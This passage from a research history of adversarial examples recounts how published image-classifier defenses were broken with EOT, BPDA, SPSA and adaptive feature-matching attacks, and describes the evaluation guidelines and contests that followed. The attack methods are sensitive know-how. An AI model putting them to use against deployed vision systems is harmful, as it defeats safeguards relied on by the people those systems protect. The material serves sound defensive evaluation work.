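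They tested this against attackers with increasing knowledge, using only images that the classifiers had originally got right. Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, kept 96.9% accuracy against an attacker who ignored the defense and used the Carlini–Wagner attack. The best-informed attacker optimized each image against 21 fixed patterns at once. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, this fooled the classifier on nearly all of those patterns, but accuracy was still 62.9% on newly drawn ones. Inception-v3's lowest accuracy, 32.8%, was against the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation budget of 10/255.

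Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible" and said that the search might not converge. EOT instead draws a few patterns at random, averages their gradients, takes a step and draws again, so the changes to the image cannot become fitted to a fixed set of patterns. With this attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%. They used a smaller budget than the one used to measure the 32.8%, and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random trials.

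The number of patterns was a poor measure of security in any case. The 12,528 patterns amount to fewer than 14 bits of secrecy, far too few for a cipher's key. Like MagNet's autoencoders, they are also too similar to serve as keys. Shifting or slightly enlarging a photograph changes it little, so progress against a few patterns carries over to the rest. Athalye and colleagues also argued more generally that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a model more robust. They would consider a claim based on the attacker's computing time only if that time could be shown to grow exponentially faster than the time needed to classify an image.

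Xie and colleagues also had evidence for their defense from a public contest in 2017, where they finished second out of 107 teams. The organizers ran the same 156 attacks against the entries and scored each defense on how many of the resulting images it classified correctly. However, the attackers were not targeting Xie and colleagues' defense in particular.

Athalye and colleagues reported results only for the randomization by itself. The contest entry had combined random resizing with a network adversarially trained on examples made against several models, and this combination had kept 86.1% accuracy under the attack on 21 patterns. RobustML, an online list of published defenses and analyses of them, records 86% as the paper's claim. When asked whether they had tried the broken defenses together with adversarial training, Athalye and colleagues answered "not usually" and added that some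 combinations did worse than adversarial training alone.

### Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken

A generative adversarial network (GAN) includes a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, trains a generator on ordinary images. To classify an input x, it searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. If the generator can produce only normal-looking images, the attacker's changes should disappear. The defense had not been shown to work on CIFAR-10, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it on MNIST.

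The search for z is a long run of gradient descent. Samangouei and colleagues had tried to attack the system by backpropagating through all of it, including this search. They placed no limit on the size of the change, yet the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the weakest version of the defense on 30% of images and the strongest on fewer than 5%. An attacker with no limit can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7, so a success rate this low means the attack was not working.

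Reparameterization suggested an attack that avoided the search. Athalye and colleagues looked for an adversarial example among the images the generator could make, by choosing z to minimize

‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The first term keeps the new image close to the original, and ℓ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. The search took 50,000 steps and less than a minute per image. The attack always succeeded, with an average ℓ2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. This showed that the generator could produce adversarial examples, contrary to the idea behind Defense-GAN.

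These images did not work against the actual defense, however. Defense-GAN should in theory leave an image unchanged if the generator can already produce it exactly, but its search for z is imperfect and ends at a slightly different image, which the classifier usually labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA instead, treating the whole search as the identity function, and reduced accuracy to 55%. The successful changes had ℓ2 distances of up to about 4.0, nearly three times the average for an undefended classifier.

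An early version of Athalye and colleagues' paper had listed Defense-GAN with 0% accuracy under attack. In the end, they counted six defenses as broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. It is hard to say how much security its remaining 55% accuracy represents, because that figure depends on an accident of the search rather than on the principle the designers had proposed, and a better attack might lower it to zero. But attackers are usually required to demonstrate success, and Athalye and colleagues had not done so for more than half of the images. That summer they suggested Defense-GAN on MNIST and the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues as challenges for other attackers.

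### What the designers answered

The designers of the LID detector told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, had studied how the number of normal images near a given point grows with distance, as measured inside the network. If doubling the distance multiplies the number of neighbours by four, the local dimension is 2; if it multiplies it by eight, the dimension is 3. They estimated this dimension from the distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

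LID(x) = −( (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) )⁻¹

Adversarial examples tended to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal images, so a simple detector could use LID to separate them. Ma and colleagues called this detector a proof of concept and wrote that the main goal of LID was to characterize adversarial examples. They ran the attacks with default settings and left high-confidence adversarial examples for future work.

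Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. With a perturbation budget of 0.015, classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

Ma and colleagues had not proposed a defense, so it would be wrong to count LID as one that failed its own claim. They had, however, run a white-box attack that tried to lower the LID values. It failed 100% of the time against the full detector, and they concluded that adding LID to the attacker's goal did not make detection harder. But the attack had failed because it got stuck. An image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves, so moving towards the current ones is a poor guide to lowering the final value. Athalye and colleagues also questioned the underlying finding, because high LID may be a feature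 of images made by certain attacks and not of adversarial examples in general.

Chuan Guo and colleagues, who had proposed the input transformations, replied on narrower points. They explained that three of the five transformations in their paper were only baselines: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colours, and JPEG compression. Of the other two, one deletes random pixels and fills in the gaps smoothly, and the other, quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. They said quilting might be stronger against an attacker who did not fully know how it worked. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the white-box one, and they offered no test of it. They had also credited their success to the attacker not knowing the random choices made at test time. Athalye and colleagues did not know those choices either, but still reduced accuracy to 1% or less within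 the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

The most consequential reply, *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020), reported that the attackers had not tested the defense as it was designed. Stochastic activation pruning, by Guneet Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero, keeping larger values more often and scaling up the survivors to compensate. It then averages the network's answers over many random runs. Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging, so to keep accuracy on normal images at about 83%, it had to draw twice as many surviving values per layer as the designers prescribed. This made the defense less random and therefore weaker.

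Against the correct version, the published attack produced the chosen wrong class for fewer than half of the images, even after 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples made against the same network without pruning, and 70% of them succeeded. They therefore used BPDA in a new way, keeping the pruning in the forward pass but ignoring it when computing the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

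The defense was therefore still broken, but for two years the evidence for this had been invalid. Dhillon and Carlini said that they could find the mistake only because both sides had released their code. They thought the attackers should have noticed it when their copy of the defense needed a different setting from the one in the paper. The repaired result makes the original claim hard to believe but does not strictly refute it, because the attack used about twice the budget. RobustML lists the claim as 51% accuracy at a budget of 4/255, and the 0.1% figure is for about 8/255.

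Dhillon and Carlini also warned against using BPDA as an automatic test. BPDA deliberately uses an incorrect gradient, and applying it carelessly often makes an attack weaker than ordinary gradient descent.

### Five warning signs and their limits

Several of the failures had been visible in the designers' own results. Athalye and colleagues listed signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients and not because the model is robust:

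1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
3. Attacks with no limit on the size of the change do not reach 100% success. With no limit, an attacker can replace the image altogether.
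4. Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggested trying at least 100,000 random changes per image.
5. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

Xie and colleagues' results showed a version of the first sign, since the fast gradient sign method left 32.8% accuracy while the far more elaborate Carlini–Wagner attack left 62.9%. The comparison is not exact because the two attacks measure changes differently. Thermometer encoding and the correct version of activation pruning showed the second sign. Defense-GAN and the LID detector showed the third.

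Athalye and colleagues reported that every defense with obfuscated gradients that they knew of failed at least one of these checks, but they did not claim that the checks would catch every case. In a talk that summer, they also advised designers to run at least 100 steps of gradient descent and perhaps 1,000, to plot accuracy against the size of the budget, and to try attacks that use no gradients.

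Over the next few years, many designers nevertheless concluded that a new defense's robustness was real if it showed none of the five signs on the list. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, parametric noise injection. This 2019 defense adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

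Popovic and colleagues trained such networks on 100 ImageNet classes with a budget of 4/255. Under a ten-step PGD attack, a network kept 50.9% accuracy without noise and 60.6% with noise in its weights. When they ran PGD with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Four other ways of adding noise gave the same pattern, with accuracy under EOT between 42.6% and 48.0%. A transformer on all 1,000 classes did too, with 27.2% accuracy without noise, 31.1% with it, and 25.9% when the attacker used EOT against the noisy version.

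Adversarial training still gave these networks considerable robustness, but the benefit of the noise disappeared. Popovic and colleagues did not repeat all five checks on their own networks, relying instead on the original designers' report that the defense passed them. Their PGD attack did beat their one-step attack, so at least the first sign of masked gradients was absent there too. They recommended adding an EOT attack to the list for any defense that uses randomness, and acknowledged that even the longer list might miss some cases.

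## 2018 to 2019: further breaks and shared rules for evaluation

In February 2018, the month Athalye and colleagues published their attacks on the ICLR defenses, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reached much the same conclusion by a different method. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* argued that many designers had improved a score without improving the safety it was supposed to measure. Over the next year, researchers broke several more prominent defenses, and attackers and designers together wrote guidelines for testing them.

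### Improving a score without improving safety

The adversarial risk L(θ) is the worst-case average loss that adversarial training tries to minimize. Designers can measure only the loss L̂(θ, f) that a particular attack f causes, which is never higher than L. Uesato and colleagues call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack:

Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f)

If a designer adjusts a defense until the attack f fails, the adversarial examples may be gone or may only be hard for f to find. The reported score looks the same either way, so Uesato and colleagues advise designers to ask whether their test would detect adversarial examples if the model had any.

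To measure the gap, they needed an attack that did not rely on the model's gradients. They used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a general search method from 1992. The attacker draws a list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel value, and runs the model on two images, x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small number. If J is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, the estimated slope for pixel value i is

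gᵢ = ( J(x + δv) − J(x − δv) ) / (2δvᵢ)

One such estimate is very noisy because all the pixels change at once, so the attacker averages many estimates and then takes a step like those in PGD.

Because δ is not infinitely small, SPSA can detect a slope beyond a flat spot. For example, the earlier defense rounds a single number x down to the nearest 0.1 and outputs the result minus 0.45, so the true gradient at x = 0.52 is zero. With δ = 0.03, SPSA compares the score at 0.55, which is +0.05, with the score at 0.49, which is −0.05. The estimated slope is 0.1/0.06, or about 1.7, so the attacker learns to lower x.

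SPSA reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10% at a budget of 8/255, close to the 9% that Athalye and colleagues had found with BPDA. It reduced the accuracy of JPEG compression on ImageNet from 15% to 0% at 2/255. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, leaving 51% accuracy where PGD left 47%. It fooled the network on only 0.2% of images where PGD had failed. This is some evidence that PGD missed few images on which that network could be fooled, though Uesato and colleagues called it "far from conclusive".

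They had correctly predicted which defenses would be obscured. But they had picked the defenses as illustrations, so their results show how large the gap can be but don't establish how common it is.

### Two defenses at a computer-vision conference

The 2018 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) accepted two defense papers that reported white-box results. Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), by Fangzhou Liao and colleagues, introduced the high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), a neural network placed in front of the classifier to remove the attacker's changes. Liao and colleagues trained it to make the classifier's late layers respond to the cleaned image as they would to the original.

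Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of both Pixel Deflection and HGD to 0% on ImageNet, using perturbations of at most 4/255, smaller than either defense's paper had considered. Attacking Pixel Deflection required BPDA, because swapping pixels has no useful gradient. HGD's denoiser and classifier together form one longer network, and ordinary PGD on that whole network produced the chosen wrong class every time. Liao and colleagues had instead computed their "white-box" examples on the classifier without the denoiser.

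Their paper acknowledged this, stating that its white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" in Carlini and Wagner's terms. Under that definition, HGD's claim still stood, because nobody had shown that attackers unaware of the defense could defeat it. Athalye and Carlini replied that the oblivious attacker, called zero-knowledge in the earlier tests of detectors, was never meant as a standard to aim for, since a serious attacker would at least consider that a defense might be in place. Their attack undermines the label "white-box" more than the measurements behind it, but most readers would have relied on the label.

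### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training had held up on small images, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran it there on 53 machines for about six days and proposed an addition. Logits are a network's class scores before the softmax. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalizes the network when an image x and its adversarial version x′ get different logits, by adding to the training loss

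λ · average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

where f gives the logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks with a budget of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. None of their ImageNet attacks took more than ten steps.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a trained ImageNet model from the official code release. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of images. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, so PGD took longer but still succeeded.

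Engstrom and colleagues also criticized the use of targeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues had recommended them on ImageNet because a successful targeted attack is a more impressive result for an attacker. Kannan and colleagues had followed this recommendation in both testing and training, but a defense that resists only targeted attacks achieves less than one that also resists untargeted attacks.

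In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted that the attack had broken the released model but said that the figures in their paper came from other, unreleased models. They were still investigating those models when Engstrom and colleagues published. Without access to those models, outsiders could not check the 27.9%.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested the idea more widely in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had examined one model trained on clean images, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. They also tested two variants from Kannan and colleagues' paper that need less computation. One of these, logit squeezing, penalizes large logits and kept 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with default settings. More and larger steps reduced this to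 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts to 5.0%. SPSA, a gradient-free attack, left 54.1%, so such attacks could also overstate robustness.

ALP did better than its variants, but its benefit was small. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, its best version kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, adding ALP to full adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 41.2% to 37.0%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether these gains were real or came from the distorted loss surface.

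### An interpretability-based detector

Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), by Guanhong Tao and colleagues, detects adversarial examples aimed at face recognition. It was a spotlight paper (top 3% of submissions) at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) explains that AmI first finds the neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes, noses and mouths. It then makes a copy of the network with these neurons strengthened and the others weakened. If the two networks classify a face differently, AmI rejects the image, on the assumption that the original answer did not rest on recognizable features.

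The abstract of *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) is the single word "No." Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, made an image that the original network assigned to it with high confidence, and checked whether the altered network happened to agree. If not, he tried another identity. This succeeded for every face, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the final images, although it wrongly flagged 9.9% of normal ones.

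Carlini described the attack as oblivious to the defense. He made each image without regard to the detector, but he used the detector's output to choose which image to keep. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 3%, so AmI was rejecting most individual attempts. An attacker with only one try might well have failed, but a white-box attacker can discard the failures in private. The AmI paper contained no threat model, so it did not rule out such an attacker. It also stated no perturbation budget. Tao and colleagues told Carlini privately that they had intended 0.01, about a third of the usual figure, and he kept to it.

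*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reported that AmI is very sensitive to its settings and that with different settings it still resists Carlini's attack. It also objected that Carlini had counted only missed detections. The finding about settings limits Carlini's result to those he tested, but it gives little support to AmI as a white-box defense, because Carlini had not designed his attack around the detector and expected that one designed for it would be much more efficient.

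### Rules written by attackers and designers

Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, in the same month as the attack on AmI. Among the authors, Carlini and Athalye had broken many defenses, while Papernot had helped design defensive distillation, Goodfellow and Kurakin had worked on logit pairing, and Mądry's adversarial training was the main defense that had not been broken.

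Under the guidelines, designers should first state a threat model precise enough to make their claim testable. With AmI, an attacker had to write to the designers to learn what would count as success. Designers should also justify the perturbation budget they choose and report accuracy on unaltered images, since a defense that ruins that accuracy may be useless where attacks are rare.

Designers should also release their code and trained weights. A conference paper of about eight pages can rarely specify a defense completely, so the code is the definitive description. Releasing it also saves others from rebuilding the defense. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long re-implementing the ICLR defenses as attacking them. Weights matter most when training is expensive, and they must belong to the model that the paper evaluated. As the dispute over logit pairing showed, two sides with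 different models cannot settle whether a published number is right.

The central rule is to test a defense with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed to defeat that particular defense. Designers should start by asking why existing attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner now regretted describing the zero-knowledge attacker without a warning, because other researchers were citing their paper to justify testing against nothing stronger. In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini added that "A 'hold out' set is not an adaptive attack". Keeping some attacks out of training, as machine-learning researchers normally do with test data, does not make those attacks adaptive.

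The guidelines then list sanity checks, which help to tell a strong defense from a faulty attack. Besides the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had published, they include these:

- Double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy falls further. If it does, the attack had not finished. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, and one defense had needed a million.
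- If the defense is random, fix the random choices and attack again. An attack that still fails probably contains a mistake.
- Remove the parts that are supposed to provide security and attack what remains. If it still looks robust, something else is interfering with the attack.
- Try any newly invented attack on a defense already known to be broken, since it is easy to write an attack that never works on anything.

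Designers should also count an image as safe only if every attack they tried on it failed. Suppose two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but an attacker who can use both fools the classifier on every image.

Carlini and colleagues warned that a useless defense could pass every item on the list, and that some of the strongest known defenses did not. They also thought that outsiders should re-test defenses even if every designer followed the advice. By their estimate, only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

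### Contests and open challenges

Fixing the rules before anyone submits a defense also keeps designers from choosing their own tests. Google Brain did this in a competition for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS), the contest in which random resizing finished second. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted programs that either altered images or classified them. The organizers ran these on 5,000 secret images, with budgets drawn from 4, 8, 12 and 16/255 and a limit of 500 seconds per 100 images. Attack programs could not query the defenses.

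HGD won with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the attacks, but its accuracy against the most effective one was 11.8%. The entry in 24th place had the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%. A defense can raise its average by stopping the many weak attacks, but a real attacker needs only the best one. Secrecy also affected the results. The organizers' baseline defense came from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), whose authors released the model after the first round so that teams could prepare white-box attacks on it. Its accuracy was 77.3% on average and 1.9% in the worst case.

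Mądry's group openly challenged others to attack its trained networks by any method, within perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In July 2018, the MNIST defense was still unbroken under these rules, despite many attempts.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation budget. A defense had to tell birds from bicycles, and attackers, who had its code and weights, could submit any picture. An attack broke the defense if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently answered the other. The model could decline to answer, but it had to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary images and make no mistakes on the ones it classified. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

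Before opening this contest, Brown and colleagues ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and they expected some entries to do well by fitting only those attacks. On the same dataset, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reported up to 95% accuracy on adversarial images when its model answered 80% of the time. That score is high by the standards of the 2017 competition, but under the proposed rules the model would have lost if it made a single confident mistake.

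### Do small pixel changes matter?

The bird-or-bicycle contest responded to growing doubt about the limit on how much an attacker may change an input. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed more than fifty defense papers and found no convincing example of a real attacker who had to make changes too small to notice. A common example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they don't have to stay close to an existing one. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture heavily because their viewers don't mind.

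Gilmer and colleagues showed how little the standard test covered. They attacked the MNIST defense of Mądry and colleagues with changes outside its perturbation budget. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defense's accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six tries. They also pointed out that an attacker can submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. Adversarial training makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

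Kannan and colleagues called the small-change rule a simplified task that suited benchmarks, and its defenders did not claim that it was realistic. The rule is convenient mainly because an image altered only slightly keeps its original label, so a computer can score millions of attacks, whereas the bird-or-bicycle contest needed people to judge each picture. Carlini and colleagues also defended the rule as a minimum test. An attacker who may alter an image freely may also alter it slightly, so a defense must withstand small changes to withstand that attacker.

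This reply justifies using the rule to refute defenses, but it does not show that a defense with a higher score under the rule is more secure. Goodfellow, an author on both sides of the argument, had originally hoped that a solution to the simplified problem would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer, Goodfellow and their colleagues reported that this had not happened, because the best defenses were trained directly on the kind of change used in the test.

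Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors about ordinary errors, arguing that designers should weigh them against adversarial errors according to how often they expect attacks. By the figures in the logit-pairing paper, ALP was worth using on ImageNet if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation relied on the robustness Kannan and colleagues had reported. At the 0.6% accuracy under attack that Engstrom and colleagues measured, ALP would provide almost no robustness to offset the extra ordinary errors, however common attacks were.

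## 2020: thirteen defenses fail despite adaptive testing

The 2019 guidelines told designers to attack their own defenses using everything they knew about them. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defenses tested with such adaptive attacks rose to one third in 2018 and to nearly all by 2020. To check whether these tests could be trusted, they attacked thirteen recent defenses, and all thirteen did worse than their designers had reported.

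### How the thirteen were chosen

Tramèr and colleagues took the thirteen defenses from papers accepted at three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose defenses that each illustrated a distinct idea, and kept only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. Each defense's designers claimed white-box robustness and either published their code or supplied it on request.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues attacked every eligible paper at one conference, so their results gave a failure rate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues picked their defenses by hand, so their results cannot give such a rate. However, they state that they reported on every defense they initially selected, so they did not omit any that they failed to break. They could still have preferred targets that looked weak, though they included at least one that they expected to withstand their attacks.

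"Nearly all" also slightly overstates the extent of the adaptive testing. By their own account, three of the thirteen papers (on the sparse Fourier transform, the Max-Mahalanobis loss and EMPIR) contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255, unless it says otherwise.

| Defense | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
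| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| The Odds are Odd | Flags images whose class scores shift under noise | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
| Generative classifier | Models how images of each class arise | Above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | Compresses the image into a few wave patterns | Over 75% on MNIST with 55 pixels changed | Median of 14.8 changed pixels fools it |
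| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains the network to place each class near a fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ in how they rank the wrong classes | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Takes a majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
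| Temporal dependency | Compares transcripts of part of a recording and all of it | Some attacks failed even with no limit on distortion | All attacks succeeded |
| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% with adversarial training | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Uses one adversarially trained detector per class | 30% and 55% (two versions) | 11% and 37% |
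| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Flags images that are too sensitive to noise or too hard to push into another class | Most attacks failed | 0%, none detected |

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for these attacks, which were simpler than the designers' own. For ensemble diversity, they began with the designers' evaluation code, which ran ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. They then reached 0% with a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. The designers had tried many attacks, but several were similar to PGD and failed for the same reason.

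Turning a Weakness into a Strength tested its detector with an attack that added four separate goals together, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimizer could meet all four at once. They replaced that attack with a search along the straight line between the original image and a confidently misclassified version. The line usually contained an image stable enough under noise and close enough to another class to pass both of the detector's checks.

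### k-Winners-Take-All and the jagged loss

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposes a defense meant to make adversarial examples hard to find instead of eliminating them. In an ordinary network, each layer passes on its positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network, each layer passes on its k largest values and replaces the rest with zero. Suppose a layer produces the values 3.0, 1.2 and 1.1, and k is 2. The next layer receives 3.0, 1.2 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 1.21, the next layer receives 3.0, 0 and 1.21 instead, and the network's output can jump.

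The gradient is undefined at each jump. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide layer with random weights, the jumps lie so close together that even a small change to the input is very likely to cross one. They also gave reasons why the jumps rarely interfere with training, which changes the weights rather than the image. Athalye and colleagues had beaten earlier gradient-hiding defenses with BPDA, which computes gradients through a smooth approximation. Xiao and colleagues addressed this attack by arguing that nobody knew of a smooth approximation for k-WTA, and that the errors of any approximation would accumulate across layers.

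In their tests, an adversarially trained k-WTA network kept about 50% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 43.6% for an ordinary network trained the same way. They also checked for one of the published warning signs, black-box attacks that outperform white-box ones, and did not find it.

The only black-box attacks they had tried were transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples made on another network. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these are often weak, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. The best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% accuracy. An attacker who queries the defended network directly can do much better.

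Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as the designers had used. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction from an image and found flat steps with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient at any point described only the step containing that point.

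They therefore averaged gradients over a wider area. At every step of the attack, they drew random noise δ with a typical size of 8/255, computed the gradient at x + δ and at x − δ, and repeated this until they had 20,000 gradients:

g(x) ∝ Σⱼ [ ∇ₓ L(x + δⱼ) + ∇ₓ L(x − δⱼ) ]

The average gradient shows the region's overall slope better than any single gradient does. The attack took 100 steps and used about two million gradients per image. It reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16% with adversarial training, and from 13.1% to 0% without it. An ordinary network with adversarial training keeps over 40% accuracy under attack, so k-WTA had made adversarial training much less effective.

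### The Odds are Odd and the scores of a normal image

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. Let z(x) be the class scores before the softmax, and let y be the class the network chooses. For every other class i, the detector computes how much i gains on y, on average, when someone adds random noise δ to the image:

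gain of i = E[ z(x + δ)ᵢ − z(x + δ)ᵧ ] + [ z(x)ᵧ − z(x)ᵢ ]

The defense rejects an image if adding noise makes any class gain more than a threshold amount on the class that scored highest without noise. For example, suppose an unaltered picture of a frog scores 10 for "frog" and 2 for "truck", and averages 9.5 and 2.2 with noise. "Truck" has gained 0.7 on "frog", which is normal. Now suppose an attacker has altered the picture so that it scores 15 for "truck" and 3 for "frog", and averages 9 and 7 with noise. "Frog" has gained 10 on "truck", so the defense rejects the image.

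On CIFAR-10 the detector caught 99% of ordinary PGD examples, with a false alarm rate under 1%. Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, as in EOT. The detector still caught 71.4% of these examples, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. They concluded that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector", although the detector had missed more than a quarter of that attacker's images.

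Tramèr and colleagues examined the two terms of the formula separately. The second term is the network's lead for its chosen class before any noise is added. PGD pushes this lead as high as it can, to 12 points in the example, while a natural image might have a lead of 8. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops as soon as the image crosses into the wrong class, so the lead is small, but a little noise pushes the image back, which makes the first term large. Combining PGD with EOT makes the wrong answer more stable under noise but leaves the lead abnormally high.

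A successful adversarial example therefore needs to look normal in both respects. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and altered the original until its scores matched, by minimizing

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖₂²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A stronger version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise and needed thousands of network runs per image, caught 10%. Also averaging the matching goal over random noise reduced detection to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on natural images. The designers had used the right method for handling randomness but applied it to a goal that made the images easy to detect.

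Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently found a very similar attack. The same idea worked on the generative classifier in the table, where matching a normal image's internal features fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier and its detector every time. Tramèr and colleagues expected the attack to be less effective if the detector protected an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to make such a network produce the scores of an unrelated image, but they did not test that combination.

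### Mixup Inference and averages of failed attacks

Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, tried to disrupt the attacker's changes by blending each input x with other images before classifying it:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)s

Here s is a randomly chosen image and λ is 0.6. The version Tramèr and colleagues tested drew s from images the network assigned to other classes, and averaged the class scores over 15 blends. Blending shrinks the attacker's changes by 40%, so a change of 8/255 becomes 4.8/255. It also moves the input far from the original image, and Pang and colleagues expected adversarial changes to work only near that image.

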